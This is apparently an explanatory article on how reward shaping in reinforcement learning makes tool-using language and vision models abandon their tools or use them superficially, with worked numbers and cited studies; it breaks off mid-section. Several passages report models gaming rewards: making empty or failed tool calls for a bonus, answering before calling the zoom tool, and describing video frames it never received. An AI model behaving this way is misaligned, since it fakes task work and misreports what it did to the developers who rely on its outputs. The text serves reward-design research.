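# Reward shaping side effects in reinforcement learning of tool-using language model agents

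## How tool-using models are trained and what reward shaping adds

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call outside software while it works on a task. The software may be a search engine, a code interpreter, a function that enlarges part of an image, or a second model that takes over a subtask. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Developers often add reward shaping, which means extra bonuses and penalties for what the model does along the way, to guide or speed up learning. For example, they may give a small bonus for each well-formed call or a small penalty for each call that fails.

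The added reward terms sometimes have unintended effects. In some training runs, the model almost stops calling a tool that would have helped (tool abandonment). In others, it keeps calling the tool but does not use the results (superficial tool use). Tool abandonment also occurs in runs without shaping, so a fall in tool calls is not by itself proof that an added reward caused it.

### The agent loop

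The agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format, with the tool's name and a value for each parameter. Software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and inserts the result into the model's text. The model reads the result and either repeats these steps or writes its final answer. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the task to the final answer, including every call and result. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) treats the record of an attempt as a list of rounds, each containing the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

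In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model's action as the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the situation it acts in as the prompt plus all the text so far. Tool calls are made of tokens too, so whether the policy calls a tool depends on how much probability it gives to the tokens that open a call, compared with those that begin an answer. Training can raise or lower that probability like any other, including by accident.

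### Rewards and the advantage

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or end state is right. It is simple to specify and leaves the policy free to find its own method. An intermediate reward is a bonus or penalty for something the model does before the end of the task, such as making a valid call, finishing a subtask, or using a certain number of calls.

Qian and colleagues' reward is an example of the intermediate kind. It gives 1 point if the output has all the required parts in the right order, and between −3 and 3 points for how closely the tool calls match a reference answer in tool name, parameter names and parameter values. If the reference is one call with two parameters, and the policy gets everything right except one parameter value, it scores three of four possible matches, which the formula rescales to 1.5. The format point brings the total to 2.5 out of a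 possible 4, whereas a checker that accepted only perfect calls would give it nothing.

How does a score become a change in the model? Yang and colleagues name two algorithms that dominate current practice. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. The other is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which does without the second network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, scores each one, and computes for each its advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of the group:

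$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of eight rollouts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right rollout then has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a limit on how much a single update can change them.

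All tokens in a rollout normally share the same advantage, so when a rollout ends in a wrong answer, training makes its sound tool calls less likely along with its mistakes. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this sharing as a source of noise in training. The original GRPO paper includes an alternative in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This method requires a reliable score for every step.

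GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses this problem. A policy that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all eight rollouts in 85% of its groups. The main practical argument for intermediate rewards is that they give failed rollouts different rewards, so the policy can learn before its first success.

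A drawback of the same arithmetic is that, on tasks the policy cannot yet solve, a penalty the developer intended as a minor correction becomes the entire training signal, at full strength, and reinforces not calling the tool. Suppose that all eight rollouts are wrong, one of them contains a failed tool call, and the developer has set a penalty of 0.2 for failed calls. Seven rollouts score 0 and one scores −0.2. After division by the standard deviation, the rollout with the failed call has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. A penalty of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because the size of the penalty cancels out.

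### The warm start and the KL penalty

The warm start also affects how a policy treats its tools. It is a round of supervised training on example rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. It is meant to give the policy some initial skill, since reinforcement cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

A warm start can also hurt performance. Qian and colleagues compared GRPO with and without one on small open models that could already follow instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from a cold start scored 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool calling. With a warm start on 400 examples before GRPO, it scored 39.3%, slightly below the original model's 42.0%. On a set of questions that required web search, the warm-started model made 3.7 searches per question and answered 29.6% correctly, while the cold-started model made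 1.6 and answered 72.0% correctly. They suspect that the supervised stage led to memorisation. These models had less need for a warm start because they could already write some valid calls, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about a policy that starts out unable to use its tool.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The original GRPO multiplies this divergence by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises. The penalty is usually meant to keep training stable. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes it as a guard against reward hacking,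 in which a model scores well on the reward without achieving the reward's intended purpose.

Developers of tool-using models often leave out the KL penalty. Qian and colleagues dropped it so that the policy could adapt more freely to their call format, and saw faster convergence with comparable performance. *JT-DA* (2025), which describes a model that uses tools to answer questions about tables, also omits it. Leaving it out removes one of the constraints that would keep tool use near its starting level.

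### What shaping can do to the objective

In general, shaping replaces the task's reward $R$ with $R' = R + F$, where $F$ is the sum of the added terms. Developers hope that the policy will learn faster with $R'$ and end up scoring well on $R$, but it may not.

The classic reward shaping failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned a reward, but moving away from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that headed away.

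Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a toy problem. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns +100. If shaping adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a forward move earns +2 while a backward move still earns −1. A loop with equal numbers of forward and backward moves then has a positive total reward, and the agent can repeat it until it has collected more than any finite reward at the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping that is not potential-based, meaning that the added reward is not the change in a score assigned to each state.

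*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) treats the bicycle example as an instance of a general error, rewarding a means as if it were the end. In that example, driving towards the goal was only a means of reaching it. A tool call is likewise a means of completing a task.

The bicycle's reward was misspecified, meaning that what it rewarded differed from what the designer wanted. Misspecification is a property of the reward, whereas reward hacking is a property of behaviour, so a reward can be misspecified for a long time before any policy learns to exploit it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also makes this distinction, following earlier formal work on when a reward can be hacked. Yang and colleagues point out that each added shaping term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and that a sparse outcome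 reward is harder to hack because it gives the policy less to exploit.

The added term can change how a model uses tools even if it doesn't refer to them. Qian and colleagues added a bonus for longer reasoning, expecting this to improve tool use. The models' reasoning generally grew longer, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on the function-calling test fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. Its largest drop was in recognising when none of the available tools suited the request, where its score fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. A 3-billion-parameter model of the same family lost about four points overall, and a Llama model of similar size lost nothing. A term that harms one model may be harmless in another, which makes these effects hard to predict from the formula alone.

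### Two ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

There are two explanations for why a policy trained with a shaped reward behaves badly. One is a wrong optimum, where the added reward has made the wrong behaviour optimal under the reward as written. The other is a training trap, where the right behaviour still scores best, but early training moved the policy away from it and the policy never returned.

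*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows both in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent moves on a 5×5 grid and loses 0.1 points with every step. A goal eight steps from the start gives a reward of 10, and there are pits four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode. The reward for a pit is normally −10, but Jueng changed it and trained the agent with Q-learning, an older algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each move. With pit rewards of +5 and +20, the agent went to a pit in all ten training runs at each value.

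Only the second result, at +20, is a wrong optimum. Rewards in this world lose 5% of their value with each step of delay, so at +5 the trip to the pit is worth about 4.0 from the start and the trip to the goal 6.38. The goal was therefore the better choice under the training reward, but the agent fell into the nearer pit so early and so often that it rarely saw the goal, and the goal's value had little chance to spread back to the start. At +20 the pit is worth 16.86, so the agent is right to prefer it under that reward. The pit becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, an easy mistake because the behaviour looks identical in both cases.

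Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a language model the way Jueng did, but one can work out how much reward a competent tool user would get under the reward function as written and compare that with what the observed behaviour gets.

#### A training trap in numbers

In this hypothetical example, a policy can either answer a question directly or call a tool once and then answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. To encourage cleaner calls, the developer subtracts 0.2 for each failed call.

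| Behaviour | Right answers | Failed calls | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50% | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unskilled tool use | 45% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Skilled tool use | 90% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The penalty does not change the optimal policy, because skilled tool use (bottom row) still earns 0.89, compared with 0.50 for direct answers. But the policy starts in the middle row, where the penalty increases the advantage of direct answers over tool use from 0.05 to 0.15.

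Let $p$ be the probability that the policy calls the tool, and let a single parameter $\theta$ control it through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,R_{\text{tool}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{direct}}.$$

Since the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{tool}} - R_{\text{direct}}).$$

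At $p = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.15), or −0.0375, three times what it would be without the penalty. If the policy's skill stayed fixed, $p$ would fall to any given level in a third of the time, with a third as many practice calls along the way. The penalty also raises the skill the policy needs before using the tool increases its expected reward. If accuracy and failure rate improve in step from the unskilled row to the skilled one, the policy reaches that point after 11% of the improvement without the penalty and after 28% with it. Even without the penalty, the tool starts at a small disadvantage, which is why a model can abandon a useful tool under a pure outcome reward.

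The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the trap hard to leave. It is 0.25 when the policy calls the tool half the time, 0.0475 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. If the policy suddenly acquired full skill at $p = 0.05$, the gap would be 0.39 in the tool's favour, but the gradient would be only 0.0185, about half the size of the one that drove the policy away from the tool. The policy will not acquire the skill that quickly, because it now rarely calls the tool and so gets little training in using it.

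Sampling makes this worse because many groups contain no tool calls. With eight rollouts per task and $p = 0.05$, the chance that none of the eight contains a tool call is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Those groups may still produce updates if some direct answers are right and others wrong, but the updates only compare direct answers with one another. Information about the tool comes from the remaining third of the groups, where usually only one rollout calls the tool, and the model is still unskilled at using it.

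A KL penalty gives only limited help. If this small model has a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 and a reference policy that calls the tool half the time, and the policy stays unskilled, $p$ settles at about 22% without the charge for failed calls. That leaves plenty of practice. With the charge, $p$ settles at about 2%. GRPO would push both figures lower because it divides by a standard deviation near 0.5, which roughly doubles the reward gap but leaves the KL term unchanged. The penalty's pull toward the reference policy also carries the factor $p(1-p)$, so it shrinks along with the reward gradient.

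Published analysis supports this mechanism for policies with more than one parameter. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer and lose points for errors. It uses the exact rule for any number of actions, in which the gradient for an action is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With two actions, this is the formula above. The paper also proves that a policy with a separate parameter for every prompt does not collapse into always abstaining. In its numerical check, such a policy kept answering 25.9% of prompts, exactly the share it was rational to answer. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on tasks where a clumsy tool call hurts also lowers the chance of a call on tasks where it would help.

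*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) extends the point to ordinary language models, under a mild condition on their gradients. When a policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others. In that paper's setting, once a model has learned to always fall back on a safe response, further training hardly moves it towards trying again.

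A policy can take thousands of iterations to escape a suboptimal action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and a fixed reward for each. When the policy began with a probability of 0.05 on the best action and 0.01 on the second best, it was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With the same rewards but those two starting probabilities swapped, it first drifted to the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away. The escape could well take longer for tool use, because a model has to practise with a tool before it is worth choosing, whereas the best action in this example was good from the beginning.

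#### A wrong optimum in numbers

In a second illustrative example, a right answer again earns 1, direct answers are right half the time, and answers that use the tool for real work are right 90% of the time. To encourage tool use, the developer now adds a reward of 2 times the share of calls that are valid. Real work involves difficult calls, and 70% of them are valid.

- One trivial call, followed by an answer from memory, earns 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.
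- Real tool use earns 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3.

The trivial call earns more reward even though its accuracy is 40 points lower. Counting calls, or valid calls, would make tool use look excellent, and the average reward would be rising.

The weight of 2 is part of the problem. Of these two behaviours, real use scores higher at any weight below about 1.33, and at a weight of 1 it scores 1.6 against 1.5. But the policy could also do the real work and add trivial calls to raise the valid share. With enough of these calls, its score approaches 2.9 at a weight of 2. Any positive weight leaves this incentive in place, because the policy can raise the valid share, and so its reward, with calls that do nothing useful.

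Remedies for the training trap do not work here. A better starting point or more attempts with the tool would help a policy caught in the trap, because the good behaviour earns a higher reward once the policy finds it. With this reward, a more thorough search only makes the policy more likely to discover the trivial call or the padding.

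## Vision models that stop using their zoom tool

A vision-language model answers questions about images and video as well as text. It normally takes in the whole picture once and then reasons in words, so it can miss details such as a sign in the background or a label on a shelf. Many developers therefore give these models a zoom tool, which crops and enlarges a chosen part of the image. In the clearest record of early tool abandonment, a model stopped using its visual tools within 240 training steps. It was trained on an outcome reward alone, with no bonus or penalty to steer it away from the tools.

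### Abandonment under an outcome reward

In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two tools to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One crops an image to a rectangle whose coordinates the model supplies. The other selects up to 8 frames from a 16-frame video. Before any further training, the model called a tool in 20.2% of its rollouts. Of those rollouts, 40.6% ran into an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer, and 23.2% ended in a right one. When the model reasoned in text alone, it was right 49.5% of the time. The model chose when to call a tool, so part of this gap may come from its using tools on harder questions.

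Su and colleagues prepared 7,500 examples for a warm start, 5,500 with tool calls and 2,000 without. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text, but a template fixed the order of the steps: describe the whole picture, call the tool on the region known to contain the answer, describe that region, then answer. When GPT-4o produced whole examples, it sometimes ignored a bad crop and still answered correctly, and a model trained on such examples could learn to ignore its tool. In 70% of the image examples, the researchers also inserted one or two bad crops before the right one so that the model would learn to recover from mistakes, but they excluded the bad calls from the training loss.

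Reinforcement learning then used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. About 55% of rollouts used a visual tool at the start, and none did after 240 gradient steps.

Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap" and name two causes. Tool calls often fail early in training, so rollouts with calls draw more negative feedback than text-only rollouts. Many training questions also don't need the tool, so the model can fall back on text reasoning, which it already does well. The early failures produce the training trap described in the previous section, and the easy questions make it harder to escape because the model loses nothing by skipping the tool on them.

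Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, saw the same collapse on different data. They trained the warm-started Pixel Reasoner checkpoint on hard visual-search questions with only an accuracy reward. At first, the model used the tool in 60–90% of rollouts, and about 85% of its calls succeeded. Tool use began to decline about a third of the way through the run and ended near zero. Broken calls probably don't fully explain the decline, since most calls succeeded and a call can run without error but still return the wrong part of the image.

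### The curiosity bonus

To keep the model practising, Su and colleagues added two terms to the reward. Let $u(y)$ be 1 if rollout $y$ uses a visual tool and 0 if it doesn't, let $\bar{u}(x)$ be the share of rollouts for question $x$ that use one, and let $n(y)$ be the number of calls. The new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha \max(H - \bar{u}(x),\, 0)\, u(y) + \beta \min(N - n(y),\, 0)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, $H = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $N = 1$. The $\alpha$ term is the curiosity bonus. It pays a rollout for using a tool, but only while fewer than 30% of the rollouts for that question do so. The $\beta$ term is an efficiency penalty of 0.05 for each call after the first.

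The reward comes from a constrained problem, which is to maximise accuracy while using tools in at least 30% of rollouts and making at most one call in each. The standard conversion into a single reward would also have rewarded the model for making fewer calls than the limit. Cutting each term off at zero removes that incentive.

With eight rollouts per question, a rollout that uses a tool receives a bonus of 0.0875 if it is the only one to do so, 0.025 if two do, and nothing if three or more do. The bonus is small next to the reward of 1 for a right answer, but GRPO magnifies it when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, just as it does the failed-call penalty in the previous section. In such a group, a rollout that makes the only tool call gets an advantage of +2.65.

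Even with the bonus, tool use fell during the first 50 steps. It then stayed level for around 150 steps, while rollouts with tools continued to receive less reward than text-only rollouts. After about step 200 tool use rose, eventually reaching about 80%, with few failed calls. The bonus can't directly explain the rise above 30%, because it stops at that level. By then, using the tool was probably increasing reward by producing more correct answers, at least on a training set with a high proportion of visually demanding questions.

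Even with the bonus, the model still needed the warm start. When Su and colleagues started from the original model, tool use fell from about 20% to 0. They present this run as their full method minus the warm start, which implies that the bonus was active. If so, the bonus may have been too small. The original model was 26 percentage points less accurate with the tool than without it, so a call lowered its expected reward by about 0.26, three times the largest bonus available.

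Helm and Gurevych got better results with the same bonus and no warm start. Their model kept using the zoom tool and scored higher with it than without it. They specified crops in absolute pixels and left out the video questions, and either change may have improved the model's first zoom calls.

### A bonus for failed calls

Su and colleagues also trained a model whose warm-start data contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With the curiosity bonus, its tool use rose at first, but then the failure rate of its calls rose and stayed high. In many rollouts, the tool returned an error message and the model answered correctly without the tool's help.

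The formula allows this because $u(y)$ records only whether the rollout attempted a tool call. A rollout could earn the bonus with a broken call and the accuracy reward by answering from text. The bonus stops above the 30% threshold, but the reward doesn't push the rate back down, because a single failed call carries no penalty if the answer is right. Two rollouts in the paper's appendix show how a model can ignore a failed call. In one, the frame-selection tool returns an error and the model describes the frames it supposedly received. In the other, the model acknowledges the problem and answers from the original video.

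The scores below cover small details in high-resolution photographs (V\*), counting (TallyQA), video (MVBench) and infographics (InfographicVQA). The last column is the plain average.

| Training | V\* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Warm start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
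| Reinforcement learning, no warm start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no recovery examples | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

The full method scores 84.3 on V\*, compared with 81.1 for the run without the bonus. V\* has only 191 images, so the difference is about six questions, but the full method also scores higher on the other three benchmarks. The model that learned to make failed calls has the lowest average of the four models trained by reinforcement learning, below even the two that stopped using tools entirely. Ranking the runs by tool use alone would therefore have placed it too high.

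The model that stopped using the zoom tool still scored 10.7 points higher than the original on V\*, while the full method gained 13.9 points. So most of the improvement did not require a model that zooms.

### How much the zoom tool contributes

Helm and Gurevych tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL without a tool on the image questions from Pixel Reasoner's training set. Its average score on four benchmarks of high-resolution images rose from 57.6% to 72.6%. The published Pixel Reasoner model, with its tool, averaged 72.3% in their tests. They estimate that about 80% of earlier zoom models' improvement over the original model came from further training on this kind of question, not from the tool.

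Comparing one model with and without its tool can therefore mislead. Pixel Reasoner's tool lift (its accuracy with the tool minus its accuracy without it) was 6.6 points in the same tests. But a model trained without any tool did as well as Pixel Reasoner with its tool, so the lift doesn't measure how much the tool added to what training could achieve.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked tool lift through training in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision-language models, one new to the zoom tool and one already familiar with it, and tested 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks, both with and without the tool. Most of the improvement from training also appeared without the tool.

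They then split tool lift into gains, where the model got a question right only with the tool available, and harms, where it got a question right only without it. Training mainly reduced the harms. The models made fewer tool calls that led them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right, and the tool's description in the prompt distracted them less. The models improved little at using the tool to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

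This weakens the case for rewarding a model for more frequent tool calls. Ma and colleagues' models mainly lacked skill at using a crop to improve their answers, and a bonus for calling the tool develops that skill only indirectly, through practice.

### Paying only when the answer is right

A developer can try to prevent empty calls by paying the bonus only when the final answer is right. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, used this conditional bonus to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to zoom, without a warm start. For a rollout $\tau$, the reward is

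$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\, R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a right answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ depends on the structure of the output, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is a bonus for zooming at least once. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

In early attempts, Zheng and colleagues found that the model rarely zoomed, and when it did, it often picked poor regions. They added the conditional bonus and filtered the training data. The filter removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly. From the questions about fine visual detail, it kept only those the model could solve once it saw the correct region enlarged. The filter addresses Su and colleagues' second cause, the supply of questions that don't need the tool.

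During training, the model first zoomed without much benefit, then zoomed often and effectively, and finally became more selective while its accuracy stayed high. It scored 90.1% on V\*, up from 71.2%.

The condition has a cost at the start of training. Suppose the model is right with probability $a_T$ when it uses the tool and $a_D$ when it answers directly, and the bonus is $b$. Calling the tool pays better only if

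$$a_T(1 + b) > a_D.$$

Su and colleagues' figures for the untrained model are $a_T = 0.232$ and $a_D = 0.495$, so the bonus would have to exceed 1.13, which is more than the reward for the answer itself. The data filter helps because it raises $a_T$ relative to $a_D$.

The model also has to succeed with the tool sometimes to earn the bonus. Helm and Gurevych point out that a policy without such early successes will not reliably learn to use the tool, a problem that affects any reward of this type. If the untrained model called the tool in 20.2% of rollouts and succeeded in 23.2% of those, about 32% of groups of eight would contain a rollout that earned the bonus. On questions where only 1% of its calls led to a right answer, fewer than 2% of groups would.

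The condition still doesn't require the crop to contribute to the answer. If the model can answer a question without zooming, one pointless zoom raises its reward from 1 to $1 + b$. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus of this kind in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* and found that the model often wrote its answer before calling the tool, which they describe as reward hacking.

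Shrinking the bonus may not help much, because its size cancels out whenever all eight answers are right. Helm and Gurevych tried bonuses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.3 and 1 and saw no trend in accuracy, although the smallest worked best. The lack of a trend is consistent with the bonus size cancelling out, but the differences in accuracy could also be noise.

#### A reward for choosing the right region

Helm and Gurevych's own method replaces the flat bonus with a measure of how much the chosen region mattered. When a rollout ends in a right answer, they take the model's crop as a good one and generate a decoy crop elsewhere in the image. They then compare how probable the model's own subsequent text $M$ is after each crop:

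$$\tilde{r}_{\text{tool}} = \log \frac{2\,P(M \mid \text{chosen crop})}{P(M \mid \text{chosen crop}) + P(M \mid \text{decoy crop})}$$

The value is positive when the text fits the chosen crop better than the decoy. In practice, it is computed token by token, with the influence of outliers limited, and adds at most 0.1 to the reward.

The model could exploit even this measure. When the decoys never overlapped with the chosen crop, it learned to guess from the whole picture, call the tool anyway, and repeat its guess with high confidence. Asked about the colour of a man's backpack in one test image, it guessed black, zoomed in on 21% of the picture, and answered black again. The version trained with harder decoys zoomed in on less than 1% of the same picture and correctly answered blue. The harder decoys began to overlap with the chosen crop after 30% of training, and the overlap then grew.

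Under matched training, the model averaged 75.4% on the four benchmarks with the contrastive reward, 74.8% with a conditional bonus, 74.3% with the curiosity bonus and 72.6% with no tool. These differences are small for the effort involved. On two other base models, the contrastive reward did worse than both simpler bonuses at this stage.

### More calls without much more accuracy

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) studied what happens when a bonus succeeds in raising tool use in *Diversity Over Frequency*. They started with Mini-o3, a model that other researchers had already trained to zoom, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. Zooming in sometimes helps with these questions, but the model also needs to see the whole scene.

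| Training | Rollouts with a tool call, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | about 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| DeepEyes conditional bonus | about 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term | about 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, tool banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

Under the outcome reward, the model almost stopped zooming by step 80 while its accuracy rose. The advantage calculation excluded overlong rollouts, so a hidden penalty on long attempts can't explain the drop in zooming. With the conditional bonus, every rollout ended up using the tool, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. On a separate depth perception benchmark, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5%, below both the outcome-reward model (76.7%) and Mini-o3 before this training (77.6%).

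Kim and colleagues found one likely reason, which is that the bonus had taught the model to look at the same place more often. At step 40 of 100, the model with the bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the one without it, but its crops were no more varied. Across 50 sampled rollouts for a question, the average overlap between crops was about 0.56 for both models. The written reasoning of the model with the bonus also became shorter and more repetitive.

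The entropy term encourages variety by raising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, whenever it drops below a target. With this term, crops overlapped less (0.49) and accuracy reached 62.9%, even though the model had nearly stopped using the tool by the end. Keeping the term for only the first 60 of 100 steps gave 62.5%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool works as scaffolding, because varied zooming early in training teaches the model to read a scene and the model keeps that ability after it stops zooming. The comparison between the outcome reward and the tool ban supports this only weakly, since the 1.1-point difference could be chance variation between runs. The entropy runs are better evidence, because the same entropy term gave no benefit when the tool was unavailable. However, the 62.9% score is the highest from any point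 in its run, so it may be slightly inflated.

So near-zero tool use may be acceptable at the end of training if the model has already learned what it could from using the tool. Kim and colleagues' outcome-reward run is a doubtful example of a model abandoning a tool that would still help, because the model that always zoomed performed barely better.

Kim and colleagues also tried the curiosity bonus, and tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps. The bonus alone doesn't explain this, because it stops once tool use reaches 30%. Mini-o3 already knew how to zoom, so perhaps a brief incentive was enough to raise the rate and nothing lowered it afterward.

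Always zooming can make a model fail on images that don't require it. Helm and Gurevych built test images by arranging pictures of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, in numbered grids. In the simplest version, a single chihuahua or muffin fills the whole image, so the model doesn't need to zoom. The model trained with their contrastive reward still zoomed on 99% of the largest such images. In 96% of cases it enlarged the number in the corner, and it answered correctly only 72% of the time. When Helm and Gurevych added a small fixed penalty for using the tool, the model stopped using it entirely.

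### Teaching tool skill before accuracy

If a model stops using its zoom tool because it uses it poorly, a developer can train it to use the tool first and to answer correctly second. ToolsRL, a method from Dong and colleagues, does this in two stages of 200 steps each. Its tools zoom, rotate, and flip the image, and draw lines and points on it.

In the first stage, the reward depends only on how well the model uses the tools, not on whether it can answer the original question. For zooming, the score measures the overlap between the model's crop and the known location of the object. The penalty for missing part of the object is ten times the penalty for including extra background, since a generous crop is still useful. For rotation, the score is 1 if the image ends up upright. Half of the tool score comes from the best step in the rollout, which encourages the model to try things out. The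 other half comes from the step the model identifies as successful, which discourages random calls.

The second stage removes the tool reward all at once and rewards the model only for right answers in the right format. The model still made about 3 to 5 tool calls per question. A model trained on answers alone made about one, and the conditional bonus raised that only modestly.

| Training | Rotated or flipped documents | Hard visual search | V\*, single objects |
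|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.2 | 28.4 | 78.2 |
| Answer reward | 62.6 | 41.9 | 93.0 |
| Answer reward and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 44.1 | 92.2 |
| Answer and tool-skill rewards together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 90.2 |
| Tool skill first, then answers | 77.3 | 46.5 | 95.6 |

The order of the rewards made a large difference. When Dong and colleagues rewarded tool skill and correct answers at the same time, the model often defaulted to text reasoning, and it did worse on rotated documents than with the answer reward alone. The two-stage model trained for an extra 200 steps, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because two variants with the same two stages, each using only half of the tool score, reached just 60.3 and 65.4 on those documents.

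The benefit depends on how much the task needs the tool. The two-stage model beat the model trained with the answer reward by nearly 15 points on rotated documents, but by under 3 on V\*. Some of the pessimism about tools in the studies above may therefore come from testing them on questions that a well-trained model can answer after one look at the image.

The first stage needs training questions with known object locations or rotations. It also had a loophole, because when the rotation training set included some upright pages, the model learned to report that the original image was already correct. Training only on rotated and flipped pages raised accuracy on the document test from 67.1% to 79.4% and cut the average number of calls from 7.0 to 4.3.

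Helm and Gurevych have separate evidence that skill with a tool can last after the reward for using it is removed. They continued training their tool-bonus models with only an accuracy reward, on the same questions used when the warm-started Pixel Reasoner checkpoint stopped zooming. These models improved by another 1 to 2 points when tested with the tool. The Pixel Reasoner checkpoint had learned to call the tool from supervised examples and lost the habit when the reward changed. Practice under reinforcement learning seems to have made the other models good enough with the tool for it to remain useful.

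### Bonuses for required tools and penalties against gaming them

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, kept the tool reward in place throughout reinforcement learning and added penalties to stop the model from exploiting it. Their model, CodeVision, manipulates images by writing code. They chose tasks for which a tool is close to indispensable, such as reading tiny text in a photograph that is upside down or mirrored. The total reward is

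$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta_1 \sum_t R_{\text{strategy}}(a_t) - \beta_2 P_{\text{cost}}$$

where $a_t$ is the model's action at turn $t$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$.

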